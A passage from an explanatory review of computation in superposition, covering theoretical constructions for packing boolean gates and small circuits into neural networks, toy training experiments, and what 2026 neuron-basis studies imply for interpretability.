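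For features that occur in few gates, Adler and Shavit use a method that resembles Hänni's chosen ANDs. Each gate has a random set of neurons that receives both inputs, and the network averages over that set and thresholds the result. They treat a feature as heavy if it occurs in more than m′^(1/4) gates. Relatively few features can be heavy, so gates between two heavy features can use random lists, as in universal AND. Gates with one heavy and one light feature need a third method, which includes a neuron that switches off part of the network when two of the most heavily used features are present.

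The gain over m^(2/3) comes from analyzing the errors more closely. Hänni and colleagues bound the total error at a coordinate as if every reading had the largest possible error. In the other construction, each feature's code has only about log m′ nonzero entries, so two codes rarely overlap and most absent features read exactly 0. The few nonzero errors are larger, but they add up to less than the total would be if every reading had an error.

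Both rates are asymptotic, so their ranking can change at ordinary sizes. For a million features, √m·log₂m is about 20,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring the constants in both bounds and the logarithmic factors in the second. The basic form of the exact construction also assumes that at most two features are present. Allowing v features multiplies the width by about v·2^v·log m, which is 160 log m for v = 5.

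### From gates to small networks

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the framework from boolean gates to whole circuits. They asked how large a single network must be to run T small networks of n parameters each, with only k of the networks receiving a nonzero input at any one time. They found that it needs about k·T·n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Capacity again depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons.

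The construction gives each small network a random subspace of the large network's activations and copies each small neuron onto several large ones. Averaging over the copies recovers the right value even if other circuits disturb a few of them. The small networks can compute with continuous values, so features no longer have to be yes-or-no, as long as each network tolerates some noise.

The calculation worked for one layer but not for several. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, reported that the earlier treatment of error propagation was wrong and that errors grew too much from layer to layer. In the corrected construction, each circuit can use only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. Linsefors expects roughly the same limit to apply to any construction that computes in superposition over multiple layers. The main source of error is active circuits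 leaking into circuits that should be inactive.

Spreading a signal over more neurons makes it more robust but also makes circuits overlap more. In the discussion of *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up, one of its authors explained that each signal marking a circuit as active was spread over six pairs of neurons. Using more pairs would have forced some circuits to share more than one neuron, and the error calculations depend on circuits sharing at most one.

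## What trained networks do and what follows for interpretability

The constructions so far have weights that someone designed or drew at random. Training by gradient descent may never reach such weights. Whether it does depends partly on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

### Why squared error discourages sharing

Most toy models of superposition use mean squared error. In their 2024 post, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni argue that this loss can score a useless answer better than a good one. Suppose exactly one of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features is true. A network whose outputs are all off by 0.01 still identifies the true AND clearly, but its squared errors add up to about 50. A network that always outputs zero misses the only true AND, yet its total is 1. The ε-linear test ranks the first network higher because it depends only on the largest error.

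The same reasoning limits how many features are worth storing. Suppose a network has stored n features along random directions in d dimensions, and each input contains one feature. Storing another feature removes a squared error of 1, but its overlap with the others adds about 1/d for each of them, or n/d in total. Storing more features therefore stops reducing the error once n reaches about d. When Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni trained the directions instead of choosing them at random, the best number of features rose to about d log d, which is still far below the exponentially many that ε-accuracy allows.

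The ε-linear test cannot be used as a loss, because it is pass-or-fail and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. A loss based on a higher power of the error is a compromise. With fourth powers, the totals in the example become 0.005 and 1, so the good answer has the lower loss. In their training runs on universal AND, the three got the best results from a loss of this kind, with a general power and extra weight on the outputs that should be 1.

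Squared error does not rule out sharing, since Elhage and colleagues used it for both their pentagon and their absolute-value network. It is unclear how far the argument applies to language models. Their loss measures only the final prediction, so how much an error in a hidden layer raises the loss depends on what the later layers do with it.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time. A fixed random matrix first mapped the inputs to overlapping directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. The trained network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and does not compute the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Braun and colleagues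 took this as evidence that the network computed more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced the gain to a side effect in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Because the directions overlap, the residual connection returns each input mixed with small amounts of the others. The neurons' actual task was therefore to fit

ReLU(x) + Mx,

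where the matrix M records the overlaps. The second term is linear, and the neurons can lower the loss by approximating part of it without computing a single additional ReLU. The gain disappeared when M was zero, even in a network that had first trained with the mixing and then continued without it. It was largest at a mixing strength of about 0.03, close to the typical overlap of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These curves come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the network's complete mechanism.

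Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which makes the target exactly ReLU(x), and changed the loss. Each input was zero 98% of the time and otherwise random between −1 and 1. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the other half. When trained on the mean fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 features about equally well, and the strongest baseline without sharing had 26 times its loss. The network spread the error evenly with every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

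The network gives each feature a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 for all others. When the feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword fire, the ReLU sets the rest to zero, and the output weights decode the codeword. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied the activations of one feature onto the codeword neurons of another. The strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair with codewords of equal length.

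They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight inside codewords, one outside them, and an output scale. This version had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. A designed code with small, even overlaps did equally well, so which neurons a feature gets seems to matter little.

These codewords, which the network learned in training, resemble the random ones that Hänni and colleagues use. But each output depends on only one input, as in the absolute-value network, so the layer never combines two features. It also computes only twice as many functions as it has neurons. Its outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking them reduces the leakage into the many outputs that should be zero.

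### A network trained on universal AND

A network that has to combine features learned a different solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network of 1,000 neurons to make all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features readable, with three features present on each input. The loss was a squared error, weighted so that three groups of pairs counted equally: those with neither, one or both features present. Without this weighting, the many false ANDs would have dominated the loss.

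The trained network has no short lists. Every neuron takes input from every feature, with one of two weights that seem to be assigned at random. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into groups according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, they output:

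| Features of the pair present | Both weights positive | One positive, one negative (sum of the two orders) | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle one and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other features that are present add noise, and averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it.

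This dense circuit, which Newgas contrasts with the random lists of Hänni and colleagues, is much closer to their result for random weights, where the read-off vectors follow the same pattern of signs. Newgas also notes this resemblance. When the first layer was frozen at random values, training produced a similar pattern of read-off weights, and learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Much of what this network does may therefore already be available before training.

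It is less clear why training produces the dense circuit. Newgas estimates the variance of a reading as about s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d·log²m) for random lists, so the dense circuit is better when s is below √d/log²m. Ignoring constants, that threshold is only about 1.5 for this network, and three features were present. At this size the theorem's formula would also put 67 of the 100 features on each neuron's list, so the comparison is weak evidence about the sparse lists that the theorem describes for large m. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, is a simpler explanation because it favours many small weights over a few large ones. It would also explain why the network kept sharing neurons when it had 4,950 of them, enough for one per pair.

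The experiment has other limits. Each input feature has its own coordinate, and the output layer has a separate output for each pair, so training rewards the network for computing every AND, which a language model's training does not do. When ten or more features were present, training also tended to find poorer solutions, such as outputting 0.4 for each feature of the pair that is present.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on formulas made of selected ANDs, which is closer to what a circuit needs. They used the signs of the learned weights to identify groups of neurons tied to particular outputs, with the inputs of each AND routed to the matching group. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* uses the same idea, under the name "computational channels", in a hand-designed construction. The signs show where a signal goes, but not whether the learned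 circuit matches the construction's accuracy or its savings in width. There is no theory yet of when training finds such channels.

### Sparse autoencoders

Hänni and colleagues derive several practical predictions from their theory. Two concern sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat the dictionary's directions as candidate features.

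The framework predicts that a layer of width d can compute with at most about d² features, so Hänni and colleagues recommend dictionaries whose size grows with d². For activations with 4,096 coordinates, that means almost 17 million directions. Early dictionaries were far smaller, but Hänni and colleagues were encouraged by a larger one that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024.

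However, the d² figure is a limit on what the weights can specify, and a trained network may have far fewer features. Better scores for larger dictionaries would not establish how many it has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes autoencoders that score well while splitting one feature into several dictionary entries. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This supports another warning from Hänni and colleagues, that a network may not use all the features an autoencoder finds, since even random layers make many unused features readable. Squared error, the usual loss for autoencoders, can also make them leave out features that the network does use.

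The other prediction is about the nonlinear function that an autoencoder applies to each reading. A ReLU with a bias of −0.1 removes interference below 0.1, but it also turns a correct reading of 1 into 0.9. If networks store features ε-linearly, Hänni and colleagues argue, a noise filter should work better:

NF(x) = x if |x| > ε, and 0 otherwise.

Hänni et al. cite two studies from 2024 in which a one-sided noise filter, which keeps only values above ε, outperformed the ReLU. This is weak support for the theory, because the filter removes an unwanted shrinkage, which should help however the network stores its features. Neither study tested the two-sided filter, which also keeps large negative readings. The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provides mixed evidence. Its features can be read linearly, as the theory assumes, but the network itself makes those readings too small, and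 a noise filter would not correct that error.

### Activation plateaus

If a trained network contains something like the error-correction layer, a small change to its activations should have almost no effect on its output, because the next correction removes the change. A larger change should cross a threshold and alter the output abruptly.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They found plateaus around the model's activations, regions in which small changes hardly affect the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. However, a network's later layers could be insensitive to small changes without restoring the values of individual features, and the network need not store more features than it has dimensions.

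The trained toy networks cannot show whether networks learn error correction, because they compute their functions in a single layer and have no next layer that needs a corrected input. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim still considered it an open question whether deeper networks learn anything like an error-correction layer.

### Features and single neurons

In the constructions, each feature involves many neurons, so Hänni and colleagues expect networks that rely heavily on superposition to have few features confined to one or a few neurons. The toy networks mostly fit this expectation. One uses 5 to 7 of its 50 neurons for each feature, and the other uses all 1,000 of its neurons for each AND. Work on large models in 2026 has found a different pattern.

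Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Neurons in many recent models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job when the two signs are counted separately.

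Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. These changes added no neurons, so a shortage of neurons probably wasn't the cause of the difficulty.

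In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

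These findings are evidence against random lists as a description of large language models. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, each neuron's list contains about 50 features, so the neuron helps compute the ANDs of about 1,200 pairs. If each of those ANDs had its own unrelated effect on later layers, the neuron would add a mixture of all these effects every time it fired. That mixture would be impossible to name, unlike the effect of the neurons that add "John".

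Sparse activity is a weaker objection to the framework. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons of a Qwen model for each token, the unit of text a model processes. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model chosen for a token raised the loss by only 2.9%. But the random-list construction also predicts sparse activity, since only about 72 of the 10,000 neurons in that example are active when three features are present. Sparse activity is evidence against dense circuits like Newgas's, in which at least two in five neurons fire on a typical input.

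The sparsity also varies with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

None of these studies counts the features a layer computes. A neuron with one clear main function can still contribute weakly to many others, and later layers can read features from combinations of neurons even when no single neuron represents them. Facts are a natural place to look for such features. Facts about Michael Jordan are relevant only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present, which is an AND, and a model can store many more facts than it has neurons in a layer. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts involve many neurons is compatible with Hänni and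 colleagues' prediction, even though the individual neurons are easier to understand than the constructions suggest.

The dispute revives the objection that a universal AND layer is better described neuron by neuron. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had conceded this for layers whose lists form natural families, but replied that such layers need not be the usual case. They argued that if superposition is common in networks, most lists will have no natural meaning and later layers will read the individual ANDs.

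That reply assumes much of what Cammarata disputes. The "John" neuron fits the case they conceded, since its inputs form a family once one knows what the neuron adds. Practical results point the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of the relevant information may lie in combinations of neurons, which would explain that gap, although the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

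Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni have a stronger reply for attention heads. A head's query-key matrix can be described without superposition, as d_head pairs of directions. The head multiplies the two readings in each pair and adds up the products. But each direction generally mixes many features and has no short description in terms of them, so a list of feature pairs is easier to understand. The neuron findings of 2026 do not apply here, because a query-key matrix contains no neurons.
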